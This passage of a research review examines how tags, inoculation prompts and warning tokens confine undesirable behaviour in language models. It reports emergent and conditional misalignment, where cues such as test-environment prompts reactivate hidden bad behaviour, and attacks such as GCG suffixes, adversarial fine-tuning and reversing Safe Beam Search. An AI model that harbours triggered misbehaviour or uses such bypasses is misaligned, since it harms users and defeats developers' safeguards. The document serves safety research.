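where $H$ measures uncertainty. When the context already predicts the label, this gain is small. For a binary tag, it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the tag itself. That is 0.47 bits if 10% of segments are undesirable and the context gives no clue, but only 0.08 bits if the context predicts the tag with 99% confidence. Training on ordinary documents, where neighbouring passages resemble each other, may therefore give a model little reason to follow the tag over the context. Castillo and colleagues cut the documents at 15% of segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. At those boundaries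 the context is misleading and only the labels describe what comes next.

To test the result, the researchers steered the model towards harmless concepts, such as rental services, while an automated attacker added text to the prompt to make the concept disappear. When the attacker had access only to the model's replies, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its concept score with labels derived from example texts, and 88% with labels derived from a one-sentence description. Two other open models of about 3 billion parameters, which received the concept as an ordinary instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%.

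The closest comparison to a conventional tag used Pythia-2.8B, an open model that the researchers fine-tuned to follow a list of attributes in its prompt. It kept 73% under the same search. Another version, fine-tuned to follow written steering instructions, kept 85%. The gap widened when the attacker could directly optimise input vectors that didn't have to correspond to real words. MANCELLE-3B kept 81%, and the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept 33% to 42%.

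It is unclear which design choice produced this robustness. In a smaller experiment with models of about 400 million parameters, shuffling the continuations made steering about 12% stronger at the highest setting, but robustness to the prompt search was similar with and without shuffling. Castillo and colleagues suspect that the small models were too poor at following instructions for the attack to make much difference. Attacks that write directly into the model's internal activations weakened steering through the separate channel about as much as they weakened other methods.

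The attacker's task also differed from the one in 2023. Castillo and colleagues tested whether a prompt could suppress a harmless topic, whereas Korbak and colleagues tested whether it could draw out abuse or personal data. Their results suggest that a label can withstand hostile context when it has its own channel and accompanies every segment. They don't show that a single tag at the start of the text would do the same in a model of this size.

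## Can ordinary prompts reactivate behaviour that was confined to a tag?

Some developers use only an undesirable label. They train the model on bad behaviour under that label, then omit the label at deployment and expect the behaviour not to appear. This can fail even without an attack. With no label present, the prompt is the model's only cue for how to behave, so an innocent prompt that resembles the labelled training data can make the bad behaviour more likely.

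Most experiments on this problem add the label during fine-tuning. The behaviour is usually harmful advice or insecure code, and the label is often an English sentence. Inoculation Midtraining, the method O'Brien and colleagues tested, uses a control token instead, so its label is closer to the tags in the 2023 experiments.

### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the first demonstration, recounted in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), models that had learned to write insecure code without being asked also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in various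 fields, and after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model. Others think the model picks up the intent behind the data, or that the effect comes from the training process itself.

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the spread. The developer begins every bad training example with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, for instance by telling the model that it is malicious, and removes the prompt at deployment. The usual explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, so there is less pressure in training to change how the model acts without it. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its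 reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

An inoculation prompt is in effect an undesirable tag written in English. Unlike the 2023 tags, it is introduced late in training, applies to a whole conversation and uses language the model has already learned.

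### How Inoculation Midtraining works

Unlike an English label, a new token shares no words or meaning with the prompts people write, and the developer can stop the model from generating it. But earlier work had found that meaningless labels inoculate poorly, presumably because they don't explain the bad behaviour, so O'Brien and colleagues taught the model what the token meant before using it as a label.

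The model was Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA base model with 120 billion parameters, which was given 600 million tokens of midtraining. Half was pretraining text the model had already seen, which helps prevent forgetting. The other half was synthetic documents about a special context named by a new "quarantine token". Most were transcripts of an AI behaving badly inside that context, with commentary explaining that it behaves well everywhere else. In the main version, the documents covered, in equal parts, risky advice, rogue behaviour such as deception, and misuse by malicious people.

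O'Brien and colleagues left the quarantine token out of the training loss, so the model learned to respond to it but not to write it, whereas the 2023 objective trained models to predict their own tags. When the researchers included the token in the loss, the model was markedly more misaligned at test time, and they could not explain why.

The researchers next trained the base model on 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which mentioned the token, to turn it into an assistant. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gave risky financial, medical or extreme-sports advice. Each of these began with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that placed the assistant in the quarantine-token context. The researchers used 64 wordings of this prompt so that the token would be the main thing the prompts had in common. At test time, the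 system prompt stated only that the model was an AI assistant.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the share of misaligned responses on 280 new questions about the same three subjects, and on six evaluations of broader misbehaviour, such as deception, power-seeking and compliance with forbidden requests. On the new questions, the main model's rate was 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a baseline that had the same risky-advice training and system prompts but not the midtraining documents. On the other evaluations, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. These figures are averages over five versions of the advice data, four of which rewrote the answers in a distinctive style, such as German or Shakespearean English. The styles carried over to prompts without the token, so the model still used some of what it had learned in the quarantine context.

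The meaning of the token explains only part of the improvement. The researchers also tried documents in which the token made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or made no difference. These reduced misalignment by an average of 9 percentage points on similar questions and 13 on the other evaluations, while documents about unsafe behaviour reduced it by 32 and 20 points. Marking the context apparently helps somewhat whatever the token means, which is relevant to the 2023 tags because they never came with an explanation.

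The method was also hard to scale. It had little effect with 10 million tokens of documents, and it worked less well with 1.8 billion than with 300 million. It was not consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. It significantly reduced misalignment on the broader evaluations for a 550-billion-parameter model, but made no notable difference on similar questions. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the failures may reflect poor settings more than model size. But a developer would have to redo the tuning for each new model.

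Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well as the token in these fine-tuning experiments. It produced less misalignment on similar questions and about the same amount on the other evaluations, and it preserved the harmless writing styles slightly better. It also needs no synthetic documents. The main argument for the token was that it might confine the behaviour more tightly than an English prompt would.

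### Prompts that resemble the training prompt

To test that boundary, O'Brien and colleagues changed one detail of the system prompt. They told the model it was in a particular mode, which they named with an ordinary English word. None of these prompts contained the quarantine token.

| System prompt at test time | Similar questions | Other evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
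| Mode named after the token | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Mode suggesting an isolated test environment | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Mode suggesting a simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Baseline model, plain assistant prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Every cue raised misalignment. The strongest removed all of the benefit on similar questions and about five-sixths of it on the other evaluations. Even the weakest removed more than half of the benefit on similar questions. A developer could easily include such a cue by accident, since it is normal to tell a model that it is running in a test environment.

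Before the risky-advice fine-tuning, the rates were 0.00 and 0.02 under all four prompts. The cues therefore did not elicit bad behaviour by themselves, even after the model had trained on the midtraining documents. The model learned to connect the cues with bad behaviour when it trained on bad advice under the token.

It is less clear what the model responded to. The instructions for generating the documents banned the English word "quarantine" except as part of the token's name, so the model probably did not learn to connect the word with the token by seeing them together. It may have inferred what the token meant. But the cues also had the same sentence structure as many of the fine-tuning prompts, and all three words suggested confinement or pretence. Testing an unrelated word in the same sentence would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

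A toy calculation shows why the sentence around a token can become a cue. Let $T$ be 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise, and let $F$ be the same for the surrounding sentence structure. Suppose that the log-odds of bad behaviour are

$$\log\frac{p(\text{bad})}{1-p(\text{bad})} = b + w_T T + w_F F.$$

If the token and the sentence structure always occur together in the bad examples, those examples determine only the sum of their weights, $w_T + w_F$. Suppose the log-odds of bad behaviour are $b = -4$ (a 2% chance) with neither present, and training raises them to $+4$ (98%) with both. The weights must then add up to 8. If they are equal, the sentence structure alone gives log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance of bad behaviour. If the token gets three-quarters of the total weight, that chance is 12%. Good examples that have the sentence structure but not the token would push $w_F$ towards zero.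 O'Brien and colleagues included no such examples in their fine-tuning data.

The bad behaviour was still intact. When the researchers put the quarantine token back into the system prompt, misalignment rose to roughly the baseline's level under the same prompt. This happened even in models whose documents had described the token as harmless, so the fine-tuning had evidently tied the behaviour to the token.

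O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. In their setup, a judge model rewarded dangerous advice. With the main version of Inoculation Midtraining, misalignment without the token stayed near zero in every training run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

But the behaviour was still not fully confined to its intended context. When the system prompt said that the model was *not* in the quarantine-token context, all three training runs still produced some misaligned behaviour. One run was misaligned on both the advice questions and a set of general questions, one still gave risky advice but behaved better on the general questions, and one improved on both. The token's presence apparently mattered more than the negation. English synonyms also brought the behaviour back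 to varying degrees, though only the word in the token's name came close to the token's effect. Three runs with such different outcomes are too few to estimate how often a negation would fail to suppress the behaviour or a synonym would reactivate it.

In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for both dangerous advice and compliance with formatting instructions. Adding similar instructions to the test questions then raised misalignment appreciably in the midtrained models, but barely changed it in models trained with inoculation prompting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt already explains the bad behaviour within the conversation, so the model is less likely to associate it with the format. The token's meaning comes from documents outside the conversation, so the model may still form that association.

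### English labels and unlabelled mixtures

Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment: the model behaves well on standard tests but badly when the prompt contains cues from its training. They found it even where nobody had added a label.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On eight standard questions unrelated to programming, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for mixtures with up to 90% insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt asking for the answer in a coding format. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate rose to 22.3%. With 90%, it was only slightly higher, at 25.0%. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

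The coding format had become an accidental label. All the insecure code had it and none of the conversations did, so it reliably predicted which kind of answer came next. A topic can also become a label. When 20% of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was safe recipes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. On each of three questions with a maritime theme, between 1.4% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

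Further training on good examples reduced these effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues still found some under the coding prompt after 10,000. The overall rate by then was 0.41%, and most of it came from two of the eight questions.

In a test of inoculation prompting, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code with a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious. As expected, the model behaved much better when that prompt was absent. But some harmless system prompts, including ones that asked for honesty or frankness, brought the misalignment back, at a rate of up to about 31%. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

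One experiment mixed 90 training examples in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary ones. The Hitler examples shared a formatting instruction, and models trained without inoculation identified as Hitler 31% of the time when a question included it. Training with an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters mostly or entirely suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs when there was no system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the models identified as Hitler nearly every time, so inoculation had made the behaviour more reliable under that prompt than it would have been otherwise. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the original. The results varied widely. Under one loosely related prompt, some runs never produced the persona and others produced it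 90% of the time.

A different inoculation prompt for the same data leaked much less, and only prompts very close to it restored the persona. The wording of an English label therefore matters a good deal, but it isn't obvious in advance which wording will keep the behaviour confined.

### How general is the effect?

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a replication with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, trained to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When given a harmless prompt resembling the inoculation prompt, the model gave 3 misaligned answers out of 721. Dubiński and colleagues had also found a low rate for this combination of model and data, so their higher figures are not typical of every inoculated model.

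Some cued answers may not be evidence of broad misalignment. If a person mentions a health problem in passing, a model trained on bad medical advice may comment on that problem and ignore the actual question, which is the narrow behaviour it learned in training. *ContextLift* (2026) checks for this in models trained on bad security, legal and medical advice mixed with general data. When the cue was clearly incidental to the request, 17%, 36% and 52% of answers were still misaligned. But in the paper's later tests, between 74% and 90% of the remaining bad answers responded to the cue instead of the question. Both kinds of answer can hurt someone, but only bad answers to the question itself suggest that a cue switches on a generally misaligned persona.

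Who writes the bad examples also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers with an inoculation prompt, then tested it with the same prompt. On the standard questions, 21.6% of responses were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With this self-written, or on-policy, data, the harmless and opposite prompts also no longer had any observed effect. This is possibly because the inoculation prompt already made the model give false answers before training, so training had less to change. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, but not Qwen3-32B.

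Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that some models write before answering, had a similar effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included their reasoning. But it also fell, to 6.3%, when the reasoning was removed and only its empty markers remained. Most of the reduction therefore came from some other difference in the data, and the reasoning itself probably contributed only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1%.

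### Predicting which prompts bring the behaviour back

If opposites and vaguely related prompts can act as triggers, a list of forbidden phrases won't catch them. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model's internal activations predict which prompts act as triggers better than the prompts' wording does.

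The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, one kind per model, using an inoculation prompt about a malicious assistant. They then tried 18 system prompts, including professional roles, direct requests for bad advice and instructions to be helpful. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the average misalignment rate was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the original inoculation prompt.

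Their predictor uses the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far at a given layer of the model. They recorded it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. Let $h(q,t)$ be the hidden state for question $q$ under system prompt $t$, and let $\mu$ be the average hidden state over all the inoculated training examples. The score for a system prompt is

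$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu\big),$$

where $Q$ is a set of questions that the researchers kept separate from the ones used to measure behaviour. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. A high score thus means that the system prompt puts the model in a state much like the one it was in during the bad training.

For comparison, they used a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences to score how similar the text of each system prompt was to the inoculation prompt. They repeated the experiment with a harmless trait, writing in capital letters. The table shows rank correlations between each score and the strength of the behaviour, where 1 means that the score ranks the prompts in exactly the same order as the strength of the behaviour.

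| Behaviour | Model size | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity failed on capital letters, probably because a prompt forbidding capitals looks a lot like one requiring them. A request to write like a town crier looks very different from the inoculation prompt but calls for the same kind of output.

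These correlations probably make the hidden-state measure look slightly better than it is. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, while the text measure had no setting to tune. The training average also reflects the subject of the training questions, which the text measure doesn't capture. But a second hidden-state score, which used only the inoculation prompt as its reference, gave a similar pattern, so the subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show that moving the hidden state towards the training average would cause the bad behaviour.

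The result fits the idea that a model infers a missing label from the context. That inference depends on how similarly the model processes two prompts, which may not look alike to a person.

### Can a different token make a tighter boundary?

If similar internal states cause the leak, behaviour tied to a token should leak less when that token puts the model in a state far from any that typed text can produce. Africa and Holmes built such a token. They froze the model and trained only the new token's vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of bad examples, with the token as the entire system prompt, and good examples under other prompts. At deployment they deleted the token's vectors, so no typed text could produce the token.

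Africa and Holmes compared training with a token to training with an English label and similar good examples, on open models of about 30 billion parameters. In the informative tests on their main tasks, typing the English label produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the models trained with that label, and at most 8% of the time in the models trained with the token. They also tried 21 prompts on extreme sports and finance, including malicious personas and strings that looked like the token. None raised the danger score of the token-trained models more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

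Training the token's vectors accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers copied the vectors of an ordinary word without training them, a string that looked like the token could bring the behaviour back. Using a special token is therefore not enough to confine the behaviour, which may partly explain the leak in Inoculation Midtraining. The two methods also differ in that O'Brien and colleagues surrounded their token with English sentences and used no contrasting good examples in the final stage, so nothing kept $w_F$ low in the toy calculation.

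The new token failed on two other tasks, sycophancy and harassment, where the English label often did better. Some typed prompts also brought out the behaviour in the models trained on medical advice. An attacker with access to the weights could search automatically for such a prompt. On one of the three models, this search recovered the behaviour almost as fully as it did in the model with the English label, so the token had hidden the behaviour without deleting it.

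### From fine-tuning labels to pretraining tags

The basic mechanism should carry over to tags in pretraining, because an ordinary prompt can share the slang, topics or layout of undesirable text even without the tag. Dubiński and colleagues expect that misaligned examples scattered through pretraining data could also cause conditional misalignment, though all their experiments used fine-tuning. A developer who tests the model without the tag, and only on polite, generic questions, could therefore miss the problem.

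The percentages probably don't carry over. In most of these experiments, the bad examples came at the very end of training and consistently showed one kind of bad behaviour. In the 2023 experiments of Korbak and colleagues, tags changed from sentence to sentence, so desirable and undesirable text often shared a document and its style. In terms of the toy calculation, the model often saw the same context with different tags, which should make it rely more on the tag and less on the context. But abusive sentences still cluster together, so the context would keep some influence.

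It is also uncertain whether tagged pretraining would produce emergent misalignment at all. A small model that has learned to write insults under a tag has no assistant persona to corrupt. If a cue reactivates the undesirable mode, the model will most likely produce more text of the kind that carried the tag. It seems much less likely to jump from insults to dangerous medical advice. The 2023 models also normally ran with a desirable tag in the context, which gave them some resistance to hostile prompts. The fine-tuned models here had no comparable protection once the undesirable label was removed.

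In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested a case closer to pretraining. They continued pretraining existing models on biology papers, with a special token before each sentence that they scored as hazardous. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. Without the token, their 14-billion-parameter model refused 86.3% of the questions in a test of hazardous biology knowledge. These questions are strong cues because they share their subject with the marked sentences, but they mostly did not elicit hazardous answers without the token.

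Explicit refusal training probably explains much of the success. It demonstrated the right behaviour with the cue present and the token absent, which Inoculation Midtraining did not do. Conditional training alone provides no such demonstrations for hazardous questions.

Lee and colleagues also tested questions that had the token typed into them. Refusals rose slightly, to 88.8%, and to 97.3% when the software split the typed token into ordinary characters. In training, however, the token had come directly before the answer, a position that only the company running the model controls. The researchers assume that this company keeps the weights private, so their results don't cover models that anyone can download.

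## Does tagging only the harmful text make safe output the default?

*Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues, uses no desirable tag. They put a warning token inside harmful passages of the pretraining text and never in safe text, so a model should treat a context without the token as safe text. If that works, a developer doesn't have to remember to add a tag to the prompt. Lee and colleagues also marked only the harmful text, using a hazard token, but they separately trained their model to refuse when the token was absent. Maini and colleagues rely more on the statistics of the pretraining text and on other safety data they added to it.

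### How the warning token works

Two classifiers rate each passage of web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers keep the higher rating. In each passage they class as unsafe, they insert the warning with a 5% chance before every word except the first. An unsafe passage of 200 words gets about ten warnings.

It is not entirely clear which ratings counted as unsafe for this purpose. The researchers' collection of downloadable models, locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, includes one whose name contains "metadata45_10p". This suggests that they added the warnings to text rated 4 or 5 in at least some versions.

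The model learns to predict the warnings along with the ordinary words, which makes it a detector of harmful text. If harmful text has a warning at 5% of positions and safe text has none, then a well-trained model that has read some text $y$ without a warning should give the warning a probability of

$$p(\text{warning next} \mid y) = 0.05 \times p(\text{harmful} \mid y).$$

This never exceeds 5%, and it rises with the model's estimate that the text is harmful.

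Maini and colleagues also tried rates of 3% and 10% and found that 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

### What a missing warning implies

Tagging only the harmful text gives a model a statistical reason to treat untagged text as safe. The reasoning below is an inference from this design, and the researchers did not test it directly.

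The chance that $n$ tokens of harmful text contain no warning is about $0.95^n$, which is 60% for 10 tokens, 5% for 60 tokens and 0.6% for 100 tokens. A long passage without a warning is therefore good evidence of safe text, but in the 2023 experiments a missing tag gave no information.

The model also has the words themselves as evidence. For an untagged text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\frac{p(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{p(\text{safe} \mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{harmful})}{p(\text{safe})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{safe})} \times 0.95^n,$$

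where the middle ratio compares how common the words are in the two kinds of text, ignoring the warnings. Suppose that 10% of the training text is harmful. After 60 untagged tokens of bland prose, which are equally likely in either kind, the probability that the text is harmful falls from 10% to about 0.5%.

By contrast, missing warnings make little difference after a short harmful prompt. Suppose someone types ten tokens that are 100 times as likely in harmful text as in safe text. The odds that the text is harmful are then $\tfrac{1}{9} \times 100 \times 0.60 \approx 6.7$, or a probability of 87%. Ignoring the missing warnings would raise that only to 92%. People don't add warnings to their own harmful requests, and ten tokens are too few for a warning to be likely.

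A longer harmful prompt doesn't necessarily make safe output more likely either. Each untagged token divides the odds of harm by only about 1.05, which is 0.07 bits of evidence of safety. The ten tokens in the example also supply an average of 0.66 bits each of evidence of harm. If a longer prompt continues in the same way, the evidence of harm grows faster than the evidence of safety.

The classifiers' mistakes weaken the default further. If they miss a share $m$ of harmful passages, those passages appear in training with no warnings at all, and the chance that $n$ harmful tokens contain no warning becomes

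$$m + (1-m) \times 0.95^n.$$

With $m = 10\%$, this is 14% for 60 tokens instead of 5%, and it never falls below 10%, however long the passage. A missed harmful passage therefore does more damage to the default than a false alarm. Maini and colleagues tuned their classifiers to catch as much harmful text as possible in order to keep it out of the safe training data, but this tuning also suits the design.

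The researchers' other data changes probably do more for short prompts than the missing warnings do. They had a language model rewrite text with ratings of 1 to 3 as educational material, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They turned text rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then into articles with moral lessons. All this text is safe, so it has no warnings, and a dangerous subject in an untagged context is no longer strong evidence of harmful text. If the ten-token prompt were only twice as likely in harmful text as in safe text, the probability of harm would be 12% instead of 87%.

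The new data helps more when the prompt resembles it. A request in a dialogue resembles the refusals, and a neutral mention of a dangerous subject resembles the educational text. The opening lines of instructions for committing a crime may resemble neither, in which case they would still be much more likely to appear in harmful text.

### Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues also use the warning when the model generates text. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate texts, called beams, and extends them in parallel, so that a text with an unpromising start can still win. Safe Beam Search adds a check on the warning. With $k$ beams, each step works as follows:

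1. Extend every beam with each of its $N$ most probable next tokens, which gives $kN$ candidates.
2. For each candidate, calculate the probability that the model would write a warning next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest warning probabilities.
4. Keep the $k$ most probable texts from the other half.

At the end, the algorithm returns the most probable remaining text. The table uses invented numbers to show one step with two beams and three extensions of each. The last column is the warning probability divided by 0.05, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that the text is harmful.

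| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of a warning next | Implied chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.040 | 80% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.002 | 4% |
| C | 0.15 | 0.025 | 50% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.001 | 2% |
| E | 0.08 | 0.012 | 24% |
| F | 0.05 | 0.003 | 6% |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B, the two most probable texts. Safe Beam Search discards A, C and E, then keeps B and D. The model never has to write a warning, because the algorithm only uses the warning's probability.

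Comparing candidates should also work better than a fixed cut-off in long texts. The longer a text continues without a tag, the stronger the evidence that it is safe, so the warning probability may drift downwards even when the content is harmful. A fixed cut-off would then become too lenient. All the candidates at a given step have the same length, so the drift should leave their ranking roughly unchanged.

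A relative test always discards exactly half of the candidates, so it needlessly throws away good continuations when the prompt is harmless and continues with the least harmful half when every candidate is harmful. The method also takes a lot of compute if the software follows the algorithm literally, because the model has to process all $kN$ candidates at every step, while ordinary beam search processes only the $k$ texts it keeps.

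### From the prompt to the decoder

In Safe Beam Search, much of the protection comes from the decoder, the software that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. In the 2023 design, it came from a tag in the prompt. The change helps a company that hosts the model, because users can edit the prompt but can't change the decoder to switch off the check. A hostile prompt can still distort the model's estimate of harm.

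Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer chooses the decoder, and ordinary decoding ignores the warning probability, so a user can bypass the warnings without any bad intent. The page for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, the main released base model, has short code for loading the model but doesn't mention the warning token or Safe Beam Search. That model may not have trained with warnings, since the page lists only the scoring, rewriting and refusal training. But locuslab also offers models whose names refer to "metadata", the researchers' term for the warnings, and anyone can download those and decode them in any way. A malicious user could reverse the test and keep the candidates with the highest warning probabilities.

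A simpler safeguard is to let the model write warnings and stop when one appears. Sampling at random from harmful text should produce a warning within 60 tokens about 95% of the time, but within 15 tokens only about 54% of the time, so very short harmful answers would often get through. This safeguard also depends on whoever runs the model. If the software hides the warnings from the reader but leaves them in the context, it may make harmful output more likely. Safe text never contained a warning in training, so even one is a sign to the model that the passage is harmful and should continue that way. A user who can insert the token into a prompt can likewise use that one token to request harmful text.

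### Results for base models

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the 2023 models had. They tested the base models before any instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Because a base model only continues text, they rewrote standard harmful requests as openings for it to complete. These prompts had no warnings, which is the case where the argument from missing warnings is weakest.

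With standard pretraining, the attack success rate was 44.1%. Safety pretraining reduced it to 28.8% with ordinary decoding and to 11.6% with Safe Beam Search. The researchers' summary compares 44% with 11% and attributes the lower figure to the safety-pretrained model, but that figure requires Safe Beam Search. A little over half of the reduction, 17.2 of 32.5 percentage points, came with the change of decoder.

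Even the drop to 28.8% does not isolate the effect of tagging, because the safety-pretrained model was also trained on the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral lessons, and the researchers report no model with only the warnings. The model behind the 28.8% figure may not have had warnings in its training data at all. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its ASR is identical to that of a model in another comparison, which lists the other data changes but not the warnings. If so, the effect of warnings under ordinary decoding is unknown.

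The further drop to 11.6% is better evidence that the model learned what the warning means, since Safe Beam Search would otherwise discard candidates more or less at random. But the comparison lacks a control for beam search itself, which favours the most probable text and can produce dull or repetitive output that a judge might not count as fulfilling a harmful request. Testing ordinary beam search on the same model would show how much of the drop came from the warning probability.

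Instruction tuning hid most of these differences from anyone testing only the finished assistants. The researchers included refusals in the tuning data for every model, and for the models trained with warnings they added some examples with warnings to preserve the token's meaning. The ASR then fell to 1.6% for standard pretraining, 0.7% for safety pretraining and 0.0% with Safe Beam Search.

The data changes barely affected general ability. Across nine benchmarks, the model trained with all of the rewritten, refusal and moral-education text averaged 42.9%, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw text. However, neither model was trained with warnings, so the comparison doesn't show whether inserting them into harmful text every twenty words or so reduces general ability.

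### When should the warnings begin?

Korbak and colleagues' models did better with tags throughout pretraining than with tags added late. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also holds for the warning token and the data changes that come with it. The researchers used the same model size and a training budget of 600 billion tokens. They introduced the full set of changes to three models after 0%, 20% or 60% of the budget, training on safe text alone until then. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout.

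The best starting point depended on the decoder. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With Safe Beam Search, the model that started at 0% was the safest. The same pattern appeared after instruction tuning. A developer who can't control how others run the model might therefore choose a later start than one who controls the decoder.

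Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may develop more durable safe behaviour if it first learns from ordinary safe text. For Safe Beam Search, they think starting early helps the model better learn the link between the warning and harmful content.

The amount of exposure may also explain the pattern. A model that starts at 0% trains on the changed data for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%, so it probably sees more harmful text with warnings in it. That would improve its predictions of the warning, which Safe Beam Search uses, but it would also give the model more training in producing harmful text, which ordinary decoding does nothing to suppress. The experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity, because an earlier start always meant more of the changed data. Each pretraining run took about a week on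 32 high-end processors. The error bars for ordinary sampling reflect repeated sampling from the models, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeated pretraining runs.

Early warnings also made harmful and safe text slightly easier to tell apart inside the model. Sam and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to distinguish the two kinds of text. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful passage higher than a random safe one. In the final layer, AUC was highest for models trained with the warnings from the start. Starting the other data changes early, without warnings, helped only slightly.

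This fits the results for Safe Beam Search, because a language model also calculates its score for each possible next token, including the warning, as a weighted sum of its final activations. But the base models' AUC was around 0.8 in every condition and varied by only about 0.03. A probe with an AUC of 0.8 ranks one pair in five in the wrong order, although a probe trained on only 1,000 passages probably doesn't extract everything the model has learned. Better separation doesn't by itself make a model's behaviour safer, since a model can distinguish harmful text very well and still continue it.

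An early start did not help against every attack. Sam and colleagues used an automated method called GCG to find a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure". With Safe Beam Search, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack much better than the one that started at 0%, which surprised the researchers. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

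The attack targeted only the word "Sure", not the warning probability. An attacker with the weights could search for a string that also lowers the warning probability of harmful continuations, so that Safe Beam Search keeps them. Resisting the original attack is therefore weak evidence that the defense would resist someone who knows which decoder the company uses.

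## What remains of the conditioning after others fine-tune the model?

Benign fine-tuning, on harmless data such as school mathematics, can accidentally weaken a model's safety behaviour. In adversarial fine-tuning, someone deliberately trains the model to misbehave, usually on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In both cases the new data normally contains no tags, because most people who fine-tune a model don't know which tags its developer used, and customers of a hosting company may be unable to insert them.

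### How untagged data changes a tagged model

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what untagged data does, although researchers have not tested these predictions directly. The model calculates a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities $p(v)$. If $y$ is the token that actually comes next, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v=y] - p(v),$$

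where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Training therefore pushes down the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability that the model gave it.

In the 2023 experiments, 99% of training sentences began with a tag, so the model gives the two tags a combined probability of about 0.99 at the start of a sentence. Fine-tuning on untagged data pushes that probability down at every sentence start, with close to the maximum strength, so the model should soon stop writing tags. This would matter most in the Python task, where the model wrote a new desirable tag before each line.

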